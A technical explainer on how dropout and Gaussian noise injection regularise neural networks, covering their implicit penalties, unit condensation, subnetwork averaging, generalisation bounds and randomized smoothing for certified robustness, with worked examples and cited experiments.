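It conflicts more sharply with the dropout experiments of Wei and colleagues, in which the same kind of averaging made language models worse on held-out text. The two groups used different noise, networks and tasks, so whether the implicit effect helps or hurts probably depends on the setting. Camuto and colleagues' own theory allows for a benefit, because heavy-tailed steps are occasionally large jumps, which let the weights escape narrow minima and spend more time in wide ones.

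## What does dropout penalise, and what solutions does it favour?

The penalty from Gaussian noise depends on how sensitive the network's output is to each unit. Dropout disturbs each unit in proportion to its activation, so its penalty depends on how much the unit contributes to the network's output. The two penalties therefore favour different solutions. Dropout's mechanism can be seen in linear regression, where the penalty has an exact formula.

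### Linear regression

Let $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j$ and apply dropout to the input features. The average prediction is still $f(x)$, and the variance of the prediction is $\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$. As with Gaussian noise, half of this variance adds to the squared loss, so the average loss over the training examples $i$ is

$$\sum_i \tfrac12\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \tfrac12\,\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2\Big(\sum_i x_{ij}^2\Big).$$

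Nothing here assumes small noise, so the formula holds at any $q$.

Weight decay and Gaussian input noise penalise all squared weights equally. Dropout penalises each squared weight in proportion to the sum of its feature's squared values. Dividing every feature by the square root of that sum turns the problem into ordinary ridge regression with strength $(1-q)/q$. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, note that statisticians normally rescale features this way before ridge regression. The dropout penalty therefore doesn't depend on the units of measurement. A length in centimetres is a number 100 times larger than the same length in metres, so it needs a weight 100 times smaller, and the penalty is the same.

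If the features are uncorrelated, dropout multiplies every weight from plain regression by exactly $q$, whereas Gaussian noise shrinks some weights much more than others. Uniform shrinkage is not very useful, because a classifier that uses only the sign of $f$ makes the same predictions before and after it.

When features are correlated, dropout favours spreading weight across them. Suppose the target is $y=x$, with $x=\pm1$, and the model receives two identical copies of $x$. At $q=0.5$, the best solution that uses one copy gives it a weight of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.25 per example. Putting a weight of 1/3 on each copy raises the total weight to 2/3 and lowers the loss to 0.167, because when one copy is dropped, the other is often still present.

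Baldi and Sadowski, in *Understanding Dropout*, derived the same kind of penalty for a single linear unit but concluded that $q=0.5$ regularises most strongly. The disagreement comes from their scaling convention, which does not divide the surviving inputs by $q$. For a fixed weight $w$, their penalty is therefore proportional to $q(1-q)$, which peaks at 0.5. But the unit's test-time weight is $qw$, and in terms of $qw$ the factor is again $(1-q)/q$, which keeps growing as $q$ falls.

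### Logistic regression and rare features

For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the loss on one example is $-yz+\ln(1+e^z)$, where $z=\sum_j w_jx_j$ is the logit. The label multiplies only a linear term, and dropout leaves the average of $z$ alone. The penalty is therefore the increase in the average of $\ln(1+e^z)$, which does not involve the labels at all. Wager and colleagues expanded it to second order and obtained

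$$R \approx \tfrac12\,\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i\sum_j p_i(1-p_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability on example $i$. An example contributes to the penalty on $w_j$ only if the feature is present ($x_{ij}\neq0$) and the prediction is uncertain. A feature that is rare and leads to confident predictions when it does occur can thus have a large weight at little cost.

The table compares three cases in a set of 1,000 documents: a rare word with a large weight, a common word with a small weight, and four rare words that always occur together. Each feature is 1 if a word is present and 0 otherwise, and $q=0.5$. In each case, the whole logit comes from the words listed.

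| Words | Documents | Weight | Weight-decay penalty | Dropout, formula | Dropout, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 10 | 4 | $8\lambda$ | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| One common word | 1,000 | 0.4 | $0.08\lambda$ | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| Four rare words, always together | 10 | 1 each | $2\lambda$ | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Weight decay penalises the rare word 100 times as heavily as the common one, while dropout penalises the rare word only about a sixth as heavily as the common one.

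The last row illustrates a qualification that Wager and colleagues make in a footnote. Dropout favours a rare, decisive feature only when it occurs alongside others that support the same class, so that the prediction stays confident. If a document's classification depends on a single word, dropping the word moves the prediction to 0.5, and the exact penalty is more than twice what the formula gives. The formula generally underestimates the penalty on confident predictions and overestimates it near $p=0.5$. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, showed that the exact penalty can fall as a weight grows.

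To test the account, Wager and colleagues simulated data in which all the signal sat in 50 rare features, each active in 4% of examples, among 1,000 nuisance features that were always active. They scaled the features to the same expected size, so that the rescaling effect from linear regression could not explain the result, and tuned both dropout and the usual squared-weight penalty to roughly their best settings. Averaged over 100 runs with 75 training examples each, dropout correctly classified 73% of the examples containing a useful feature, compared with 66% for the squared-weight penalty. Accuracy over all examples was 55% and 53% respectively, because four fifths of the examples contained no signal and no method could do better than guessing on them.

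That simulation was built to suit dropout, so the real text data are better evidence. Logistic regression was more accurate with the dropout penalty than with the squared-weight penalty on all six document classification tasks, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The penalty does not depend on the labels, so Wager and colleagues also estimated it partly from unlabelled documents. This improved accuracy further on five of the six tasks and reduced it on the sixth.

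The sum $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)x_{ij}^2$ is the curvature of the loss along $w_j$, so dropout penalises a weight in proportion to how precisely the data determine it. AdaGrad, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, uses similar information and, like dropout, helps rare features. Wager and colleagues show that a close relative of AdaGrad solves a small dropout-regularised problem at each step.

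### Dropout on the last hidden layer

The same derivation works for a deep network if dropout acts only on the last hidden layer and the loss is squared error. Whatever the earlier layers do, the output is a weighted sum $f(x)=\sum_j v_jh_j(x)+c$. Call $v_jh_j(x)$ the contribution of unit $j$. Dropout multiplies each contribution by an independent random factor, so the penalty per example is half the variance of the sum:

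$$R(x)=\tfrac12\,\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j\big(v_jh_j(x)\big)^2.$$

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, prove this formula, which is again exact at every $q$.

In the three-unit classifier from the opening section, the contributions are 2, −1 and 0.5, and their squares sum to 5.25. At $q=0.5$ this sum should equal the variance of the logit over the eight on/off patterns, and calculating it directly from the eight logits gives 5.25. Because the classifier uses cross-entropy, the formula needs the factor $p(1-p)$ and becomes approximate. It gives 0.39, and the exact penalty is 0.38.

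The contributions of 2 and −1 partly cancel in the logit, but the penalty adds their squares. If the three units each contributed 0.5, the logit would still be 1.5, and the sum of squares would fall from 5.25 to 0.75. Dropout therefore discourages units whose contributions cancel each other.

It also discourages concentration. If a single unit carries the whole output $s$, the variance is $s^2(1-q)/q$. If $m$ units each carry $s/m$, the variance is

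$$m\cdot\Big(\frac{s}{m}\Big)^2\frac{1-q}{q}=\frac{s^2}{m}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The next table applies this at $q=0.5$ to one example with target 1. The last column gives the output that minimises squared error plus penalty.

| Equal units $m$ | Penalty at output 1 | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

So dropout favours redundancy, and at a fixed keep probability its penalty shrinks as the layer gets wider. For 100 equal units to have the same penalty as one unit at $q=0.5$, the keep probability would have to be about 0.01, which leaves one unit active on average. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, find that the penalty persists in the wide limit only if the learning rate is also very small.

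Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, tested dropout on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset (10 million ratings by 72,000 users). Their model represents each user and each film by a list of numbers and multiplies the lists together to predict a rating. The length of the list corresponds to the layer's width. Of the four keep probabilities they tried, from 0.6 to 0.9, the best was 0.9 at width 30, 0.7 at widths 70 and 110, and 0.6 at widths 150 and 190. The formula also predicts that the best keep probability falls as width grows, but wider models overfit more without dropout and may have needed a stronger penalty for that reason too. At width 190, the typical error was 0.772 with dropout and 0.784 with plain SGD, even though Arora and colleagues gave plain SGD an advantage by choosing its best stopping point on the test set.

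### Does the penalty reproduce dropout?

Zhang and Xu tested whether the penalty can replace dropout's random switching. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on the first 1,000 MNIST images, with squared loss. One version used dropout on the hidden layer, and the other added the penalty to the loss instead. Test accuracy was 79% with neither and over 88% with either, and the two versions stayed close to each other across dropout rates. The final training loss and penalty size were also almost the same in both.

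This is fairly direct evidence, because they used the whole training set at every step, so mini-batch noise could not affect the result. For this network, the gain came from the explicit effect. This does not contradict the language-model experiments of Wei and colleagues, where the randomness itself mattered, because the learning rate here was small and Zhang and Xu derive a second term that grows with the learning rate. Their exact formula also covers only one dropout layer at the end of the network, and practitioners often use several.

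### Aligned units

Dropout also changed what the hidden units computed. Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) on a one-dimensional curve, starting from large random weights that barely move in ordinary training. Networks with and without dropout both fitted the training points. Without dropout, the input weights kept their scattered initial directions and the fitted curve wiggled between the points. With dropout at $q=0.9$, the input weights gathered along a few directions, which Zhang and Xu call condensation, and the curve was much smoother.

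They ran two experiments to find the cause of the condensation. In the first, they trained without dropout until the loss was small, then switched to dropout or to the explicit penalty. In both cases, the network left its original solution and moved to a condensed one. In the second, they trained without dropout on mini-batches of two examples, which makes the steps very noisy, and found no significant condensation. The penalty seems to be responsible, and noise in general is not enough.

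A short calculation for two units explains the alignment. List each unit's contributions over the training examples as a vector, $o_1$ and $o_2$, and suppose that the network fits the data, so $o_1+o_2=o^*$ is fixed. Write $o_1=\tfrac12o^*+d$ and $o_2=\tfrac12o^*-d$. Then

$$|o_1|^2+|o_2|^2=\tfrac12|o^*|^2+2|d|^2.$$

The first term is fixed, so the penalty is smallest at $d=0$, when both units make the same contribution on every example. If the data contain at least two different inputs at which both ReLU units are active, the units can contribute equally on every example only if their input weights (including the bias) point in the same direction. With a single training example, weights pointing in many different directions can give the same contribution, and Zhang and Xu note that dropout produces no condensation in this case.

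Dropout's preferences for aligned directions and for spread-out contributions are therefore linked. Dropout spreads the computation over many units, and the penalty is smallest when those units are copies of each other. The resulting network has many active units but computes a simple function that a much narrower network could also compute.

Most targets need more than one direction. Suppose that the output is a sum of several distinct patterns over the training examples, where pattern $k$ has size $a_k$ (the root of its summed squares), and that $m_k$ equal units produce it. The sum of squared contributions is $\sum_k a_k^2/m_k$. With $m$ units to share out, the minimum has $m_k$ proportional to $a_k$, and the sum is then

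$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_k a_k\Big)^2.$$

If 1,000 units are divided between two patterns of sizes 3 and 1, the dropout penalty is lowest when 750 units produce the first and 250 the second, so that every unit contributes the same amount. The penalty then depends on the total size of the separate patterns, which favours using few of them.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied networks with one linear hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. They proved that, at every global minimum, the product of the lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors is the same for all hidden units. The penalty then depends only on the linear map the network computes, and is the square of that map's nuclear norm divided by the number of hidden units. The nuclear norm is the sum of the map's singular values, which are the strengths of its independent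 input–output channels.

An example with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units shows the whole effect. The true map multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 1. Without dropout, the network learns both channels. At $q=0.5$, the best strengths $a$ and $b$ minimise

$$\tfrac12(3-a)^2+\tfrac12(1-b)^2+\tfrac14(a+b)^2,$$

which gives $a=2$ and $b=0$. The weaker channel disappears, and both hidden units then compute the first one, each supplying half. Here the preference for few directions has a clear cost, since the second channel was real. With a wider layer the penalty would be weaker, and the network would keep both.

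*On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the result to deep linear networks. The result requires several outputs. With one output there is only one channel, and Arora and colleagues point out that dropout in a deep linear network then only rescales the solution.

Nonlinear networks have fewer guarantees. For ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs and zero training error, Zhang and Xu proved that if two units switch on in the same direction and have kinks at different places between the same two neighbouring training points, merging the kinks lowers the penalty while keeping the training error at zero. For larger networks the evidence is experimental. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, dropout reduced the number of distinct weight directions in the layers Zhang and Xu examined.

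Alignment can help on new data when the target is simple. Zhang and Xu trained a network of 1,000 units on data generated by a network with two tanh units, which has six free parameters. With dropout, the large network predicted well once it had more than six examples, but it predicted badly without dropout. This target favours condensation by design, so the result does not show how often real tasks have such simple structure.

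### Averaging over subnetworks

Textbooks still present the original account of dropout as an average over many subnetworks. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, lecture notes from 2026, introduces dropout as a way to imitate an ensemble with little computation, but notes that shared weights make it different from a real one. The averaging account combines two claims, that the full network approximates the average of its subnetworks and that this averaging is why dropout works.

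The first claim is well supported. Baldi and Sadowski show that in a linear network of any depth, the full network with rescaled weights gives exactly the average output, because units are dropped independently and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Hinton and colleagues identified that for a single logistic output, the full network gives exactly the normalised geometric mean, which differs from the ordinary average. In the three-unit classifier, the average probability over the eight dropout patterns is 0.68, while the pass without dropout gives 0.82.

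In deeper nonlinear networks, the error builds up from layer to layer. Baldi and Sadowski sampled 10,000 dropout patterns for a network with four hidden layers of 1,200 units, trained on MNIST. The gap between a unit's average activity across these patterns and its activity in the clean pass grew only slowly with depth.

Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, made the comparison exact by evaluating all $2^{20}$ (about a million) dropout patterns in networks with two hidden layers of ten ReLU units each. On each of seven two-class tasks, the test error of the single clean pass did not differ significantly from that of the true geometric mean. The test errors of the geometric and ordinary averages never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points.

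The evidence is weaker for the second claim, that dropout works by averaging different subnetworks. Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 networks on MNIST, each with its own weights and a fixed dropout pattern, and averaged their predictions. The error was 1.66%, against 1.06% for one network trained with dropout. If averaging were the whole explanation, the two results should have been closer. The comparison is imperfect because 360 is a tiny fraction of the possible subnetworks and the training settings suited dropout. Still, it suggests that training all the subnetworks with shared weights is itself a strong regulariser.

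In their other, more informative experiment, they kept the same random switches but trained each subnetwork to improve the whole ensemble's prediction, whereas ordinary dropout trains each one to predict the label by itself. This variant, which they call dropout boosting, had no discernible advantage over ordinary SGD.

For squared loss, the average loss of the subnetworks is the loss of their average prediction plus a penalty, which is half the variance among their predictions. Ordinary dropout minimises the whole sum, whereas dropout boosting minimises only the loss of the average prediction, so it has the noise without the penalty (exactly with one dropout layer before the output, and approximately in deeper networks). Training with dropout therefore reduces the disagreement among the subnetworks. This is odd for an ensemble, since conventional ensembles benefit from members that make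 different mistakes, but the reduced disagreement helps to explain why a single pass without dropout represents the subnetworks so well.

### Co-adaptation

The other original explanation was that dropout stops units from depending on specific partners. In 2025, Chizat and colleagues still described both explanations as hypothetical. The penalty partly supports this second one, because a unit that corrects another unit's mistakes contributes with the opposite sign, and the penalty counts both contributions in full instead of letting them cancel.

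Arora and colleagues measure co-adaptation by how much of the flow a few units carry. They define the flow through a unit as the size of its outgoing weight times the root mean square of its activation. In networks trained to distinguish handwritten 4s from 7s, higher dropout rates spread the flow more evenly across units. Plain SGD also tended towards even flows to some degree, and the effect of a given dropout rate weakened as the network got wider, in line with the $1/m$ in the penalty.

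Even flows do not make units independent, though. In the condensation experiments, units became near copies of one another, and in logistic regression, dropout puts a smaller penalty on features that occur together and agree than on features that stand alone. Dropout removes dependence on any particular unit, but it encourages units to agree. The original account, in which each unit learns something useful in many different contexts, omits this agreement.

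### From the penalty to generalisation

A penalty improves accuracy on new data only if it rules out functions that overfit. Arora and colleagues proved that the dropout penalty limits overfitting in networks with one hidden ReLU layer. Their proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random $\pm1$ labels. A class that cannot match random labels has a small generalisation gap.

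If the flows of all units sum to at most $\alpha$, the complexity is at most

$$2\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{rank}(C)}{\beta n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\operatorname{rank}(C)$ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. The constant $\beta$, at most one half, is the smallest fraction of a weighted sum's mean square that survives the ReLU. Dropout controls $\alpha$ because, for $m$ units, the total flow is at most $\sqrt{m\sum_j(\text{flow}_j)^2}$, and the sum of squared flows is the dropout penalty without its constant factors.

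Many small contributions incur little penalty, so a given penalty allows a larger total flow when the width $m$ is larger. A matching lower bound, up to a constant and a factor involving $\beta$, shows that this dependence on width is not an artefact of the proof. In the experiments on 4s and 7s, where every network fitted its training set perfectly, the generalisation gap grew with width and, at every width, fell as the dropout rate rose. Networks with smaller values of $\alpha/\sqrt n$ also had smaller gaps.

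The penalty does not bound the weights. Arora and colleagues construct networks with a penalty of at most 1 and arbitrarily large weights, which is possible because a weight can be very large along a direction in which the inputs barely vary. Several earlier generalisation bounds for dropout assume bounded weights, which dropout alone does not ensure.

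## How does a smoother function give a smoother decision boundary?

A flatter function does not guarantee a simpler decision boundary. Noise flattens the function that a network computes, but a classifier's predictions depend only on the sign of the logit $z$. Dividing every logit by ten makes the function ten times flatter but leaves the boundary $z(x)=0$ unchanged.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting a network's slope does not restrict its decision boundary. Dividing any network's outputs by its largest slope gives a function with slope at most 1 and the same predictions. For any boundary, the signed distance to it (positive on one side, negative on the other) is a function of slope 1 that is zero on the boundary. They trained one slope-limited network to trace a nearly fractal snowflake, and another to 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100,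 a set of photographs in 100 classes, with random labels.

### The loss connects slope to boundary

An example is a training set of five points on a line: class 0 at −2 and −1, class 1 at 1 and 2, and a point at −1.5 wrongly labelled class 1. To give the class 0 points a logit of −2 and the class 1 points a logit of +2, the function must rise from −2 to +2 between −2 and −1.5, an average slope of 8, then fall just as steeply between −1.5 and −1. Without the mislabelled point, it only has to rise from −2 to +2 between −1 and 1, an average slope of 2.

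Dividing the logits by ten would reduce the slope from 8 to 0.8, but it would also lower the probability given to each training label from 0.88 to 0.55 and raise the loss per point from 0.13 to 0.60. Because a low loss requires large logits, the network can reduce the slope only by moving the boundary away from the data or by removing parts of the boundary.

The distance from an input $x$ to the decision boundary depends on the size of the logit $z(x)$ relative to its slope. If the slope never exceeds $K$, this distance is at least $|z(x)|/K$, and rescaling the logits leaves the ratio unchanged. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds image classifiers around this bound. Camuto and colleagues report that adding noise to the activations widens the margins between the data and the boundary.

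How closely a network with a fixed slope limit fits its data also depends on the loss. Béthune and colleagues showed this on a toy problem where each class had a small cluster holding a tenth of its data. They kept the slope limit fixed and multiplied the logits by a constant inside the loss. The network fitted the small clusters when the constant was large but not when it was small.

### The best possible response to input noise

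For input noise, the optimum has an exact formula at any $\sigma$, so it goes beyond the small-noise penalty. Suppose the network receives a noisy input $x$. It could have come from any training point $x_i$, and by Bayes' rule the probability of each origin is proportional to the Gaussian density at the distance between them. The label attached to $x$ is therefore random, and the single prediction with the lowest average loss, under squared loss or cross-entropy, is its mean:

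$$p^*(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i(x)},\qquad w_i(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|x-x_i|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $y_i$ is 0 or 1. Koistinen and Holmstrom identified this as a standard estimator from statistics, kernel regression. For classification it amounts to the Parzen window method, which estimates each class's density by placing a small Gaussian on every training point and picks the class with the greater total. With two training points at $\pm1$ labelled $\pm1$, the formula gives the function $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ from the discussion of the slope penalty.

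The formula assumes that the network can represent $p^*$, that training reaches the optimum, and that there are unlimited fresh noise samples. Reed and Marks point out that ordinary training specifies a target only at the training points, whereas training with noise specifies one everywhere.

The boundary runs where the total weights of the two classes are equal. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the closest training point takes almost all the weight, so the classifier copies that point's label. A larger $\sigma$ blurs this nearest-neighbour classifier. In Reed and Marks's example with 14 points in the plane, the blurring smooths the boundary and removes its small features.

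*Noise Injection* connects Gaussian noise to the heat kernel, the formula for how heat spreads from a point. If a unit of heat at each class-1 point and a unit of cold at each class-0 point diffuse for a time proportional to $\sigma^2$, the decision boundary is the line where the temperature is zero. An isolated hot spot among cold ones soon vanishes.

### Erasing an island

On the five points, the nearest-neighbour rule puts an island of class 1 around −1.5, reaching from −1.75 to −1.25. At the stray point itself, the point's own weight is 1. Its two class-0 neighbours lie 0.5 away on either side, so together they weigh $2\exp(-0.125/\sigma^2)$, and the points at 1 and 2 are too far away to matter. The island disappears once

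$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{0.125}{\sigma^2}\Big)>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \sigma>\sqrt{\frac{0.125}{\ln 2}}\approx0.42.$$

| $\sigma$ | $p^*$ at −1.5 | Class-1 island | Main boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | −1.75 to −1.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | −1.64 to −1.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | none | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.37 | none | −0.27 |
| 2 | 0.46 | none | −1.03 |

The island barely narrows until $\sigma$ is close to the threshold, then vanishes quickly. Even then, the weight of the wrong label shifts the main boundary to the left. At $\sigma=2$ the boundary has passed −1, and a correctly labelled training point is on the wrong side.

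If the label at −1.5 was correct, the same noise has erased a real feature. The formula contains only distances and labels, so it gives the same result for a labelling error and a rare but genuine case. More data can distinguish the two. With two class-1 points at −1.5, the island would disappear only if $2\exp(-0.125/\sigma^2)$ exceeded 2, which is impossible for any $\sigma$.

The right amount of noise should fall as the training set grows. Holmstrom and Koistinen proved that, under suitable conditions, training with noise recovers the true error function as the number of examples grows and the noise shrinks. In their four-dimensional classification experiment, the average noise level that cross-validation selected fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for one class and from 1.61 to 1.35 for the other as the training set grew from 44 to 176 points.

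The same experiment also tested the kernel formula itself, with noise levels chosen in the same way. The formula misclassified 20.1% of new cases at 44 training points and 16.4% at 176, between one and two percentage points more than the noisy network. A network with 44 weights cannot represent the formula exactly, and this limitation seems to have helped here. In a one-dimensional regression, where noise was also added to the targets, the formula was clearly better than the network. The label average is therefore a guide to what noise pushes a network towards, but reaching it is not always desirable.

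### Many dimensions

On a line, noise of $\sigma=0.1$ moves a point by about 0.1. In $d$ dimensions the squares of the coordinates add up, so the noise vector has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, that is $0.1\times28=2.8$, and almost every draw has nearly this length.

However, the image moves only about 0.1 in any one chosen direction. If a flat stretch of boundary lies 0.3 away, the noise pushes the image across it in about one draw in 740, even though the image moves 2.8 in total. This is because most of the movement is in directions irrelevant to the class.

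This makes label averaging much weaker than the island example suggests. A point surrounded by $n$ points of the other class, all at distance $D$, loses its island when $\sigma>D/\sqrt{2\ln n}$. For a mislabelled digit with 100 correctly labelled ones at a distance of 5, the noise would have to reach $\sigma\approx1.65$, which would obscure an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1. At $\sigma=0.1$ the ideal network would keep the wrong label and act as a nearest-neighbour classifier. If noise of that size helps in practice, it must be because real networks cannot easily fit such a function, so the slope penalty determines which of the functions they can fit is learned.

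Real data also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. If the training points all lie in a flat subspace, noise perpendicular to it multiplies every weight $w_i$ by the same factor, which cancels in the formula, so the ideal network would ignore those directions. With a finite number of draws, the cancellation is imperfect. Skurichina, Raudys and Duin (2000) show in *K-Nearest Neighbors Directed Noise Injection in Multilayer Perceptron Training* that, for a simple density-based classifier, the perpendicular noise reduces the effective number of draws.

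Their remedy was to add noise only along the lines from each training point to its nearest neighbours of the same class. In small networks on artificial data, this beat ordinary Gaussian noise when training sets were small and the data varied in few directions, but not when the data varied in many directions.

### Averaging predictions at test time

Noise can also smooth a boundary after training. Reed and Marks (1999) suggested running an overtrained network on many noisy copies of an input and averaging the outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight robustness guarantee for a version of this idea. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that a base classifier $f$ predicts most often on $x+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$.

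Suppose that $f$ gives class A on a fraction $p>\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies. The smoothed prediction then stays at A for every shift of $x$ shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$. At $\sigma=0.5$, a fraction of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64 and a fraction of 0.99 gives 1.16.

The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with $p$. For a shift in a given direction, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Moving $x$ by $r$ lowers the fraction for A to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half exactly while $r<R$. The proof uses no property of $f$ other than $p$, so it holds for networks of any size. No larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about $f$.

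In the five-point example, smoothing the nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions removes the island at $\sigma\approx0.37$, when fewer than half the noisy draws centred at −1.5 land inside it. Training with noise needed $\sigma=0.42$, because it averages labels at the training points without accounting for how much space each point's region occupies. At $\sigma=0.2$, the smoothed island still extends about 0.25 to each side of −1.5, and the guarantee covers a distance of 0.16 on each side.

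In practice, practitioners combine randomized smoothing with noise injection during training, because a network trained only on clean images gives nearly worthless votes on noisy ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for an earlier method that smooths with Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.5 measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes, that method certified 10.6% of images without noise in training (guessing gets 10%) and 55.7% with it.

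Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that bounded decision regions shrink as $\sigma$ grows, as in the island example, and found that some classes lose much more accuracy than others. With noise of $\sigma=0.12$ in both training and prediction, a CIFAR-10 classifier recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars, its best class. At $\sigma=1$ it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships, its best class at that noise level.

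The certified radius is also small compared with the length of the noise. The fraction $p$ has to be estimated by sampling, and even 100,000 draws that all agree certify a radius of slightly less than $4\sigma$. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) contrasts this with the noise length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, a gap that widens with dimension. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, so $\sigma$ can grow with resolution.

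That reply does not help against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 covers a change of less than one brightness level out of 255 in every pixel. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a broad family of noise distributions the certifiable change per pixel must shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$ as the input dimension $d$ grows.

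Certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a guaranteed radius, has nevertheless improved. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report 64.4% and 52.4% for a later method that cleans up each noisy copy with an image-generating (diffusion) model before classifying it.

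Using a single $\sigma$ for all inputs still means trading accuracy against certification at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, that method classified 86.6% of images correctly at $\sigma=0.25$ but certified none at radius 1, while at $\sigma=1$ it classified 48.0% correctly and certified 19.3% at radius 1. Sun and colleagues proved that $\sigma$ can vary between inputs as long as it is constant within the certified region, and they used a second smoothed network to choose it. Their method had higher certified accuracy at most radii than the best earlier method of varying $\sigma$, but it took 23 seconds on average to certify an image, compared with 14 for standard smoothing.

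Randomised smoothing now competes with networks that limit the slope by design. Hu and colleagues scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters, and the networks' certificates hold with certainty and need no sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* narrows the gap in computation by replacing much of the sampling in randomised smoothing with a calculation, which makes certification almost ten times faster.

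### Why dropout has no such formula

The label average exists because input noise defines a fixed, infinite training set before training begins. The average loss then depends only on the function the network computes, so one can ask which function minimises it. The same is true of dropout on the input coordinates. With two coordinates, dropout can turn each training point into any of four points. One of these is the origin, whatever the point's class, so the best prediction there is the unweighted average of all the labels.

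Dropout on hidden units does not define a fixed training set. Its penalty depends on how the network builds its function, and it shrinks when more units share in producing the same output. The best function is therefore defined only for a given architecture and width. The same is true of Gaussian noise on hidden activations.

Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout as data augmentation*, tried to express hidden dropout as input noise. For each training example and dropout pattern, they searched for an altered input that would produce nearly the same hidden activations without dropout. They argue that a single input is unlikely to match all the layers of a large network, but they found approximate matches for networks with two hidden layers. Networks trained without dropout on the original and altered inputs were about as accurate as dropout networks on MNIST and slightly more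 accurate on CIFAR-10.

The altered inputs depend on the current weights, so they had to be recomputed on every pass through the data. Dropout thus resembles training on extra points that move as the network learns, so there is no fixed set of points over which to average the labels. The practical difference is visible in the one-dimensional toy regressions of The Orange Duck's *Noise, Neural Networks, and Flow-Matching* (2024), where input noise produced a curve like a nearest-neighbour fit, flat around each data point, while dropout at $q=0.5$ removed the bumps of the unregularised curve without creating flat steps.

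## What do toy classification experiments show about decision boundaries?

In two-dimensional experiments, networks trained with input noise usually have simpler decision boundaries than those trained without it. The effect of dropout depends on which property of the boundary one measures, and some of the measurements seem to contradict each other.

### How to measure smoothness

With two input coordinates, one can colour the plane by predicted class and look at the boundary. Judging by eye is subjective and does not work for an image with hundreds of pixels, so researchers have developed numerical measures.

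One approach is to count the pieces of a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear. Its linear regions are the parts of the input space where the same units are active. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), following Hanin and Rolnick, defines the density of regions in the plane as the total length of the lines between them divided by the area. These regions describe the whole function. To describe only the decision boundary, one can count the straight pieces of the curve $z(x)=0$.

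Boundary volume is the size of the decision boundary, which in the plane is its length. A straight boundary across a square of side 1 has length 1, and 2% of random points in the square lie within 0.01 of it. Adding a circular island of radius 0.1 around a stray point increases the length by 0.63 and the share to 3.3%. In high dimensions nobody can compute the boundary's size directly, but one can still estimate the share of points close to it.

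Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how far the network stays undecided. They draw a straight line from a training image to an altered copy that the network assigns to another class. The thickness is the average length of the stretch on which the gap between the two class probabilities lies within a chosen range, such as 0 to 0.75. For a linear classifier with two classes and weight vector $w$, this range gives a thickness of

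$$\frac{\ln 7}{|w|}\approx\frac{1.95}{|w|}.$$

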